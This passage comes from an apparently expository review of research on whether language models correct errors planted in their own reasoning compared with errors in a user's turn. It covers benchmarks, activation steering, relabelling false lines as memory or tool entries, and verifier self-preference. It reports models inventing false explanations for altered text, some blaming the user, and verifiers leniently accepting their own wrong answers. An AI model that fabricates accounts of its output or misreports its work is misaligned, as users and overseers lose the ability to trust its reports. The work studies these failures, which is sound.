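| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.490 | 0.134 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.458 | 0.689 | 0.317 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 0.113 | −0.031 | −0.050 |

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% in its own. On a task of tracking objects as people swap them, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 93.1% of the time in the user's turn and 12.7% in its own, a blind spot of 0.864.

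Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. The Qwen3 models are the most informative here because a user can switch their long reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3 14B succeeded on 11.7% of own-turn errors with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. The model therefore had the ability to recover in both modes, but used it far more often with reasoning on. Reasoning models often began their continuations with an objection. QwQ-32B, for example, began with "Wait," in 72.5% of its GSM8K-SC continuations.

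Experiments on tool use give some independent support. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 968 dialogues in which an assistant uses outside software tools. The 12 models they tested reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. The models also did much worse when examining their own earlier tool use than when examining a dialogue between other parties. However, users and assistants probably make different kinds of mistakes. The task on the models' own tool use also required them to repair the error, which would make it harder regardless of who had made the mistake.

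### What the word "Wait" does

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Average success on errors in the model's own turn rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 20.0% to 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait" on the two harder datasets. With "But", success was 61.1% on GSM8K-SC and 43.0% on PRM800K-SC.

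With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% across the datasets, about the same as the 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on an earlier version of V3. Tsui concludes that ordinary models already have the ability to correct themselves but need something to activate it. Adding one word cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the results support this conclusion for planted errors.

However, adding "Wait" in effect tells the model that there is a mistake. In ordinary text, the word in the middle of a calculation usually means that the writer has noticed something wrong, so a model that predicts text well should predict a correction next. Because every item in the benchmark does contain a mistake, the test can't show whether "Wait" makes a model better at detecting errors or just more likely to abandon any answer, right or wrong.

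### Changing the model's internal representation of the role

Tsui also changed the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Activations are the long list of numbers a model computes at each position in the text it processes. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers, and one direction distinguished errors in the model's own turn from errors in the user's turn. While the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui kept the text the same but shifted the activations along this direction, towards their usual state for an error in the user's turn.

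The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with a shift of strength 3. The fourth column shows the result of an equally large shift in a random direction, as a control.

| Dataset | Own turn, no shift | Own turn, shifted | Own turn, random shift | User's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 18.1 |

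Tsui found the direction using only GSM8K-SC, so its effect on the other two datasets suggests that it represents something general about the conversation. Qwen2.5 7B needed a stronger shift. At strength 5, the model's success on GSM8K-SC rose from 19.0% to 60.8%, compared with 89.5% when the error was in the user's turn. On SCLI5, where the model's blind spot was already small, the shift had no clear effect.

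This is good evidence that activations along this direction affect whether a model corrects an error, but weaker evidence that the direction represents only the role. The two conditions used to find it also differ in whether the model is starting a new reply or continuing one. At strength 5, Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before making its correction, as if a user's message had just ended, so the direction may partly represent the point at which a new reply should begin.

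"Wait" seems to work in another way. Adding it moved the activations along the role direction by the equivalent of a shift of only 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, far too little to explain the improvement. Tsui suggests that it works through a separate association, learned in pretraining, between such words and the re-examination that follows them.

### Why training might produce a blind spot

Tsui's explanation is that post-training data rarely includes examples of an assistant correcting its own mistake. People who write example answers submit polished ones, and people who rate answers prefer them. The frequency of correction markers, such as "Wait" and "but", fits this explanation. These words are rare in human demonstrations but common in text from models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a right final answer even if the model made mistakes on the way. Counting markers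 is only a rough measure of correction, because a writer can use "but" without correcting anything or correct a mistake without using a marker.

To test the explanation more directly, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a small set of 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, a public collection of reasoning traces in which a model works through problems and often corrects itself. This reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average.

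| Dataset | Success, user's turn (%) | Success, own turn (%) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 0.889 → 0.212 |

On GSM8K-SC, the blind spot after training is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347. Part of the fall comes from the success rate on errors in the user's turn, which dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. If that rate had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 1 − 0.363/0.652 = 0.443, so most of the improvement comes from a higher success rate on errors in the model's own turn. However, on two of the three datasets, the fine-tuned model was worse at answering users whose messages contained an error. The blind spot is best read alongside the two success rates because a ratio can hide this decline.

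Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, because Tsui left out traces longer than 1,024 tokens and most of the mathematical ones exceeded that. The model still improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit rather than more mathematics. The habit could be checking for mistakes, or it could be a more general tendency to keep working instead of ending the turn, which would raise the score even if the model were no better at recognising errors. Based on a control run, Tsui attributed a large share of the effect to the corrections in the examples, but the control text still contained passages that tried and rejected wrong options.

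These results support part of the argument about tutoring dialogues. Both explanations start from a shortage of text in which a speaker makes a mistake and then corrects it unprompted. Tsui's explanation focuses on polished answers in post-training, while the tutoring explanation focuses on pretraining transcripts in which one person makes a mistake and another corrects it. The fine-tuning experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations, because adding self-corrections would help in either case and the experiment did not vary the amount of tutoring dialogue in pretraining.

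### What changes besides the role label

An error in the model's own turn has a different role label from one in the user's turn. It also comes partway through an answer, and the most natural continuation is to finish that answer. Similarly, a person reading a script aloud would be less likely to stop and object than a person asked for comments afterwards, no matter who wrote the script.

In the user's turn, the model can also succeed without noticing the error, by ignoring the planted solution and solving the problem from the beginning. These models could solve most school word problems, so an 88.1% success rate on GSM8K-SC may largely reflect ordinary problem-solving. In its own turn, the model has to abandon the solution already written there before it can start again.

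Li's experiment with older models also suggests that fresh attempts account for many corrections. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 26.8% of its errors without a hint about where its mistake was, but 15.5% with a hint based on its own attempt to locate it. Claude 3 Haiku's share fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Some of the hints may have been wrong, but pointing to a single step could also have made the models less likely to start again.

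A study could separate the role label from the position by putting the error in an assistant turn that has already ended, then having the user ask the model to check it. The model would begin a new reply in both conditions. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the label alone by relabelling a claim within a single conversation and counting only replies that named the error.

### Whether models notice that somebody changed their text

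A model might treat a planted error differently from one it wrote itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B was less confident when predicting other models' text than its own. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no such difference, and it grew with model size. They also tested versions of OLMo-3 32B released from several stages of training. The difference was absent before post-training. It appeared after training on example conversations, at first only for text under the assistant label, and extended to other text at a later stage.

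When asked directly, models could also report that somebody else had written the beginning of their turn. If they treat a planted error as someone else's, they might be more willing to correct it than a mistake of their own, and the benchmark would understate the blind spot. But inserted text could just as easily disrupt their reasoning and make the blind spot look larger. Their lower confidence does not show which effect is stronger.

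Models hardly ever comment on such a change unless asked about it directly. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered the output of 19 open models while they were answering 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. The replacements were 100 words and one phrase, "Mandela effect" (a false memory that many people share), which gave 10,100 trials for each model. Three of the 19 models judged all the replies by majority vote.

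The share of replies that remarked on an out-of-place word ranged from 1% for Phi-4 and one of the Gemma 4 models to 46% for Qwen2.5 14B. The correct explanation, that a word had been replaced, appeared in at most 1.3% of any model's replies and in less than 0.1% of replies across all models. Between 62% and 97% of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word.

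Models that did comment often invented an explanation. Qwen2.5 72B apologised for "rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week and explained that it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5 14B suggested that "doormat" in its answer about the alphabet was the user's typing error. Gemma 3 27B described an unexpected "scarf" as its own attempt to be playful.

The replacements did affect the models' predictions. Cetoli measured surprisal, which is −ln p nats for a token with probability p, over the eight tokens after each replacement. For all 19 models, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an unaltered answer, so the typical probability of these tokens was about 6% to 42% lower. The size of the rise did not predict whether a model would comment on the odd word. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which commented in only 13% of replies.

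Any text becomes harder to predict after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it, so higher surprisal is not evidence of self-monitoring. Cetoli did not put the same altered text in a user's message, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have noticed the odd words more often there. The software also kept replacing "the" when a model tried to comment, which made it almost impossible for the model to name the missing word. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, some of them in compressed form, and some may have run with their reasoning mode inactive.

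The benchmark is still relevant to Tsui's results. If models rarely mention a nonsensical word that somebody has put into their answer, they are unlikely to mention that a plausible arithmetic error came from somebody else. But noticing odd words and correcting wrong answers may be separate abilities. Phi-4 corrected 80.8% of the trivial errors in its own turn, yet it was among the models least likely to mention a misplaced word.

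### Mistakes the models really made

Planted errors have the advantage that the model usually knows enough to correct them, whereas natural mistakes often happen because it doesn't know enough. Tsui tested this by taking mistakes that three small models had made and presenting them to the same models in a user's message.

| Model | Type of mistake | Number of mistakes | Success in the user's turn (%) |
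|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Factual (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3 |

The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their mistakes when these appeared to come from the user, whereas Llama 3.1 8B had corrected 65.2% of the planted GSM8K-SC errors in the user's turn. Difficulty accounts for only part of the gap, since leaving out the two hardest sources of ProcessBench problems raised the rates to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

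The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to how many everyday mistakes a model would correct if it treated its own text as somebody else's. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong. At a 10% success rate, it would fix two of those mistakes if they were presented as a user's work. If it also reviewed the 80 correct answers, it might spoil some of them.

Tsui calls these percentages a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the model had the knowledge to catch. A model that fails once may still have the knowledge, which a better prompt might have brought out. The bound is not strict, because a model that retries a problem will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. The test also covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models have more knowledge, so they could have the knowledge to catch a greater share of their mistakes.

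GPT-4 recognised a far higher share of its own false claims in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but the questions in those experiments led it to answer before working through the problem, and each follow-up question was about one simple fact. The ProcessBench mistakes come from solutions that the models had worked through step by step. A model can recognise a hasty mistake much more easily than one it made in its best attempt at the problem, and changing the role label cannot give it knowledge it never had.

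## Whether the role label alone decides if an error is named

Chen and colleagues, unlike Tsui, had the model start a new reply in every condition. The planted wrong line always stays in the model's reasoning, and an instruction to check that reasoning always comes last. The conditions differ in whether the model also sees an identical copy of the line and, if so, under which label. A reply counts as a correction only if it explicitly identifies the planted line as wrong.

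### How the experiment worked

The researchers prepared each task in four steps:

1. The model solved a problem, writing its reasoning in marked blocks.
2. The researchers added a false line, such as "5 × 16 = 96", as a new block of reasoning.
3. The model continued for two turns, with no request to check anything.
4. The researchers kept the task only if the model had not corrected the line.

Each model then received every kept task in five versions. The baseline added only an instruction to audit the reasoning, identify any wrong intermediate result and correct it. The other four also included a copy of the false line just before that instruction, presented as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait,", the output of a calculator tool, or a memory entry (a note inside a "memory" tag in the system's turn).

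The problems were school arithmetic, generated puzzles about the order of five things, and multiple-choice logic questions. Nine models were tested on these problems in 12 settings, with 30 tasks in each. The table shows the percentage of replies that named the error and omits the "Wait," version.

| Model and problems | Audit only | User message | Tool output | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
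| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, ordering | 0 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple choice | 67 | 73 | 83 | 80 |
| Phi-4, arithmetic | 20 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B, arithmetic | 30 | 97 | 30 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
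| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 67 | 73 | 67 | 90 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning), arithmetic | 53 | 50 | 53 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

In ten of the 12 settings, at least one label produced a statistically significant gain, and the largest gain in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 points. Llama 3.3 70B never named an arithmetic error when it had only the audit instruction, but named 86.7% of them when the copy was a memory entry. gpt-oss-20B already named 76.7% with only the instruction, which left little room for improvement, and its gains were not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, named the error in all 57 of its trials, with or without a copy. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee a high baseline, since Qwen3 30B started at 53% with its reasoning mode on.

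The most effective label depended on the type of problem. Memory entries usually worked best for arithmetic, and user messages usually worked best for the ordering puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that models reject a claim most readily when it comes from a source that would normally make that kind of claim, but they did not test this. Starting the message with "Wait," was no better than the plain copy in 10 of the 12 settings.

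The table probably overstates the effect relabelling would have on an ordinary set of tasks. The researchers kept only tasks on which the model had ignored the error in its own reasoning, and they applied no such filter to errors in a user's message. This biases the sample towards failure in the baseline, although the audit instruction gave the models another chance to name the error there.

The judge is a smaller concern. Llama 3.3 70B rescored 200 replies and agreed with the original judge, Qwen2.5 72B, on 92.5% of them. In 14 of the 15 disagreements, Qwen had accepted a reply that Llama rejected. Agreement was lowest on Qwen's own replies, at 82.5%, which could indicate self-preference. But Qwen judged all five versions of each task, and slight leniency could not produce gains of 50 points or more.

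### Repeating, wrapping and labelling the line

Repeating the line draws attention to it and places it next to the audit instruction, whatever label the copy has. To separate these effects, the researchers ran more controls in one setting, Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic.

| How the line appeared the second time | Errors named (%) |
|---|---|
| Not at all (audit only) | 16.7 |
| In the model's reasoning again | 23.3 |
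| In square brackets, with no role label | 33.3 |
| After "NOTE:", with no role label | 36.7 |
| Inside a tag called "x", with no role label | 40.0 |
| As a user message | 43.3 |
| In the system's turn, inside a tag called "xqzy" | 30.0 |
| In the system's turn, inside a tag called "note" | 50.0 |
| In the system's turn, inside a tag called "context" or "reference" | 53.3 |
| In the system's turn, inside a tag called "retrieved" | 63.3 |
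| In the system's turn, inside a tag called "memory" | 70.0 |

Repeating the line inside the reasoning added 6.7 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. A memory entry in the same position added 53.3 points. Repetition and closeness to the instruction therefore explain little of the larger gain.

Chen and colleagues credit the role label with the 30-point gap between the plain "x" tag (40.0%) and the memory entry (70.0%), but this comparison changes both the role and the word in the tag. With the nonsense tag "xqzy", the system role reached only 30.0%, no better than brackets with no role. The word "memory" therefore matters at least as much as the role. The word may also need the role to work, since the researchers did not test a "memory" tag outside the system's turn.

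The user message contained no such word, and on this setting it did hardly better than the plain "x" tag. It did far better than the audit alone in several other settings, but the researchers did not run the plain wrappers there. Nor is an outside role always enough. Llama 3.3 70B named 3% of arithmetic errors in a tool's output, against 60% in a user's message. (Gemma's unchanged 30% for tool output has a simpler explanation. Its conversation format has no tool role, so the copy never reached the model.)

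Wording also mattered more than the role in a different kind of experiment. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions along with a note recommending a wrong answer. Moving the note from the system's turn to the user's, while keeping it just before the question, changed the error rate by 3.4 to 5.6 points. Attributing the note to the session's organiser or a professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points, or about 25 when the note also included a false argument.

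The size of the memory effect also varies. Across five wordings of the audit instruction, the memory entry's gain on Qwen2.5 72B ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points, and the main experiment used the wording with the largest gain. When the researchers reran the same tasks for another comparison, the baseline rose from 16.7% to 30.0% and the memory result from 70.0% to 80.0%. The gain was positive every time, so the effect is very likely real in this model, but 53.3 points is at the high end of the estimates.

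### Addressability and its rivals

Chen and colleagues explain their results by addressability, a model's ability to treat a particular claim as a distinct thing that it can name and reject. When a false claim appears in a memory entry, the model can reply that the memory is wrong and explain why, but it has no such name for the same claim in the middle of a long working-out. On this view, the model can check the claim in either place but has no practised way of singling it out in its own reasoning.

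An alternative explanation is that the copy shows the model where the error is, since the researchers repeat only the false line. They answer that the copy inside the reasoning gave the same hint and barely helped. But that copy may look like the model confirming its own result, whereas a user who suddenly writes "5 × 16 = 96" before an audit seems to be questioning it. Pointing to the line probably accounts for part of the gain, because even the plain wrappers raised the rate by 17 to 23 points with no change of role. However, the different tags in the system's turn all pointed to the same line, and their results still ranged from 30% to 70%.

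An outside label may also work by prompting the model to check. The researchers tested this by leaving the false line in the model's reasoning and adding general warnings. Telling Qwen2.5 72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors reduced the naming rate from 16.7% to 3.3%, and telling it that its arithmetic might be wrong reduced the rate to zero. With an instruction to restate each intermediate result and then verify it, the rate was 23.3%. The model often checked by recalculating the answer, but it seldom mentioned the false line.

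The evidence from GPT-4o is less favourable to addressability. In a comparison on about 18 tasks, GPT-4o named 31.6% of the errors with the audit instruction alone. This rose to 63.2% with Self-Refine, a published method in which a model critiques and then rewrites its answer, and to 72.2% with the memory entry. Self-Refine therefore achieved most of the gain without relabelling anything. With Self-Refine, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B named errors less often, so the need for an outside label may be specific to some models.

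The gains might also come from a habit of answering other speakers. Chen and colleagues explain the problem in a similar way. They suspect that post-training rewards models far more for responding to users, tools and system messages than for commenting on their own reasoning. This also resembles the explanation based on tutoring dialogues, in which the model learns to correct somebody else's last remark. The experiment can't show whether models are unable to refer to their own claims or habitually don't.

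Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested 52 models on conversations in which the user and the assistant had given conflicting information about the same thing. Most of the models with ordinary post-training sided with the user, while base models and reasoning models were close to neutral. Training on human preferences strengthened the bias towards the user, and training on reasoning weakened it. The models that favour the user therefore cannot have a habit of disputing whatever a user writes, and the extra weight they give to the user's words could lead them to accept a false claim as easily as to examine it.

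Whether a model names an error seems to depend on the task. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to false statements in users' messages. When users asked for search terms or academic papers about a false statement, only 65.3% of replies pushed back, and typically fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. Direct refutation was more common when users asked whether the statement was true. A model therefore seems to need something like the audit instruction, in addition to an outside label, before it names an error.

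Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on instructions when they planted false claims in tasks that the models had originally solved correctly. Qwen2.5 72B adopted the false claim in 83.3% of arithmetic tasks when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from an outside source. A one-sentence instruction to treat the memory entry as true and not verify it raised that 3.3% to 70%.

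The researchers also looked for the effect inside Qwen2.5 72B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's final-layer representation of the relabelled line and the audit instruction to predict whether the model would name the error. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. With only 30 tasks in five versions, and one averaged representation for each, it could easily have missed a real signal. But for now, addressability only describes the models' behaviour, and the mechanism behind it is unknown.

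In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a piece of reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one faulty example, the probe would rank the correct one higher about 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. The models nevertheless rated their confidence in faulty reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, against 4.87 for correct reasoning. These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who predicted whether the model would mention an error rather than whether the reasoning was wrong. A model could register an error internally without being any more likely to name it. Yuan and colleagues were also unable to use the signal to repair the errors.

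### Naming an error and silently recovering from it

A model can recover from an error silently, reaching the right answer without correcting the false line in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues rescored the models' arithmetic replies for final answers and found that this was common. The table shows each model's results as percentages of the 30 tasks.

| | Qwen2.5 72B, error named | Qwen2.5 72B, answer right | Llama 3.3 70B, error named | Llama 3.3 70B, answer right |
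|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| User message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Memory entry | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

With the audit instruction alone, Llama 3.3 70B named none of the errors but still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Relabelling made no statistically significant difference to either model's final answers, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. Llama's accuracy fell by 13.3 points under the memory label, with a plausible range from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes commits to another wrong value when it announces a replacement for the false one, and that silently starting again leaves it free to reach a different result.

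Ni's experiment also suggests that attribution matters little for final answers. Before the misleading note, Ni sometimes showed the model a correct worked solution it had written earlier. On questions the model got right only some of the time, this reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points when the solution appeared as the model's own previous turn and by 22.2 when it appeared as another participant's. With a false argument attached to the note, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. A difference of up to about five points between the two attributions is still possible, and Ni tested only one model.

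Earlier work had treated silent recovery as a separate behaviour. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, let each model continue, and sorted the recoveries by hand according to whether the model named the error. GPT-4 named an error most often when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Its silent recoveries depended much less on such evidence. Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms.

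In Yee and colleagues' experiment, all three models named more errors when the prompt gave a general warning to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes, and silent recoveries generally became rarer. Chen and colleagues' warnings had mostly the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 72B. Yee and colleagues' warning may have worked because it came before the reasoning began rather than after the error, but the models were also different.

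Reasoning models can also recover silently. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of three smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On school word problems, the models left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B explicitly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and recovered silently in 20.1%. None of these models had an audit instruction, which may explain why they named fewer errors than the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, which named every error in the study by Chen and colleagues.

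Some of the reasoning models' successes on Tsui's benchmark, which scored only final answers, may therefore have been silent recoveries.

Silent recovery may largely result from planting errors in the reasoning. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered, their models recovered from a wrong conclusion in less than 2% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no silent corrections in ordinary model output, except where the model had probably seen the problem during training. Adding a false line to otherwise sound reasoning leaves most of the correct working in place, so the model has more to recover with than when it makes the mistake itself.

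A silent recovery, in which the model reaches the right answer without naming its error, may be good enough for someone who wants only the answer. It is worse for anyone who relies on the reasoning, such as a student following the steps or a program that uses an intermediate value, because the false line remains in the text. People can also miss a correction that is too indirect. In an experiment with 300 people, *Pushback in a Haystack* found that ambiguous replies could leave readers' false beliefs uncorrected.

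### Whether models "cannot" correct themselves

Chen and colleagues were responding partly to Huang and colleagues, who found that asking a model to revise its reasoning without outside feedback often fails to improve it and can make it worse. Many people summarise this well-known result as showing that models cannot correct themselves. Kamoi and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on when models can do so, and some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

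Given only the audit instruction, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B usually reached the right answer on these planted errors but did not usually name the error. They evidently had the knowledge to name it, because they often did so when an identical copy appeared in another place. Saying that models "cannot" correct their errors is therefore too strong, whether correcting means reaching the right answer or naming the error. It is also too general, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20B named most of the errors without help.

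Neither better final answers nor frequent revisions are enough to show that a model has named an error. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) covers 29 combinations of models and tasks and attributes most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to changes in format. A second attempt can turn an answer that the scoring program could not read into one that it can. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training methods that made models revise their work often but left them less accurate than methods that produced fewer revisions.

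A more defensible claim is that models have trouble finding their errors. The relabelling experiment does not test this, because the researchers knew which line was false and copied only that one. In practice, suspicious lines would first have to be identified some other way, such as by using a second model or looking for disagreements between several attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues therefore present relabelling as the later stage of a process that still needs an error detector.

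Such a detector would sometimes flag correct lines, and the researchers did not test what happens when it does. They argue that a false alarm would do little harm, because models adopted false claims from outside sources at most 3.3% of the time. But that figure does not measure how models treat true claims, and a model that rejected everything in a memory entry would also adopt very few false ones. Like Tsui's benchmark, the experiment therefore cannot show whether the memory label improved the models' sensitivity or merely lowered their criterion.

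## Whether models hold text they wrote to the standard they apply to others

Suppose a teacher believes that 7 × 8 = 54 (it is 56). She will mark that answer correct on every paper, including her own. Now suppose she and a pupil each get ten questions wrong on a test. She wrote what she believed, so she marks all ten of her own wrong answers correct. She marks two of the pupil's wrong answers correct because they happen to match her false beliefs. She misses more of her own errors even though she marks both papers by the same standard.

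A model can miss an error in its own text through shared ignorance, meaning that as critic it lacks the same knowledge it lacked as writer, and would miss the error whoever made it. Leniency is a double standard, in which the model accepts an answer of its own that it would reject from another writer. Tests that use planted errors mostly avoid shared ignorance, but it is a problem again in tests that use mistakes a model really made.

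To show that a model is more lenient toward its own text, a study would have to compare the model's errors with other writers' errors that it finds just as hard to detect, ideally the same wrong answer from both sources. The study would also need correct answers from both sources, to separate how readily the model calls an answer wrong from how well it tells wrong answers from right ones.

### Wrong answers about medical images

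*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how models judge their own errors and other models' errors. Six small open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then checked every wrong answer, including its own, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. Since all the answers were wrong, any verdict that accepted one was a mistake.

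Raw acceptance rates would be misleading, because some models accept almost anything and some models' errors are harder to spot. The researchers therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates these influences. In simplified form, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = V + G + D + S + random effects

Here p is the probability that the verifier accepts the wrong answer. V is the verifier's general tendency to accept answers, G is how likely verifiers in general are to accept the generator's errors, and D is the effect of the dataset. S applies only when the verifier is checking its own answer. The random effects allow for differences between questions, between inputs, and in how well each verifier handles each question. The odds ratio e^S would be 1 if authorship made no difference.

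| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

All six verifiers accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. If a verifier accepted half of the other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepted 70% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 would mean that it accepted 90%.

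These controls do not remove the effect of shared ignorance. They would account for the teacher being a generous marker and for the pupil's errors being obvious, but not for her belief about 7 × 8. That belief matches what she wrote, and S measures that kind of match. The random effect for each verifier and question helps a little, since it accounts for a model finding a question hard. But it treats all wrong answers to that question alike, and a model may believe one and reject another. Jin and colleagues accept that their result doesn't identify the mechanism and that shared blind spots may contribute.

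Other results from the same experiments suggest that they contribute a lot. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. The new answer repeated the error, or was compatible with it, in 75.7% of cases and was right in 8.3%. A model that reaches the same wrong answer twice would probably also accept that answer if someone else had written it.

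Authorship itself also could not have affected the verifier's judgement, because the verifier would have received exactly the same input if another model had written the same short answer. Any extra acceptance of a model's own answers must therefore come from what the model tends to answer or how it tends to phrase it.

To find out whether the effect was limited to errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The researchers conclude from the 7.1-point difference (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) that a general preference for one's own output can't fully explain the result. That conclusion depends heavily on Gemma 4, whose difference was 26.0 points,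 compared with an average of 3.3 for the other five models.

A more lenient criterion for a model's own answers, as calculated by the formulas, does not prove a double standard. The formulas give that result when a model accepts more of its own answers, right and wrong alike. A critic that judged every answer by comparing it with its own opinion would behave in the same way. It would accept its own wrong answers as well as its right ones, and it would sometimes reject another model's right answer to a question that it would have got wrong itself.

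These models were poor critics. They accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers and, judging by their balanced accuracy, about 81% of their right ones. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.34 and a criterion of about 0.72. In 68 cases where Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted a "yes" or a "no", the researchers showed it the opposite answer to the same question, and it accepted that too in 63 of them.

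The researchers then tried a stricter procedure, MirageCheck, on answers that a model had accepted. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image. It then looks at the image with both answers hidden and records what it sees. It then decides which answer the record supports, without being told which one it gave first.

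MirageCheck reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 71.0% to 39.5%, but the acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 81% to 62%. By the same rough calculation, sensitivity rose from 0.34 to 0.57, while the criterion fell from 0.72 to almost zero. Most of the change came from the model objecting more often. But sensitivity also rose modestly with the same model and no outside help, so the model had the information to catch some of these errors when the question was narrow enough.

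### Shared errors in proofs and programs

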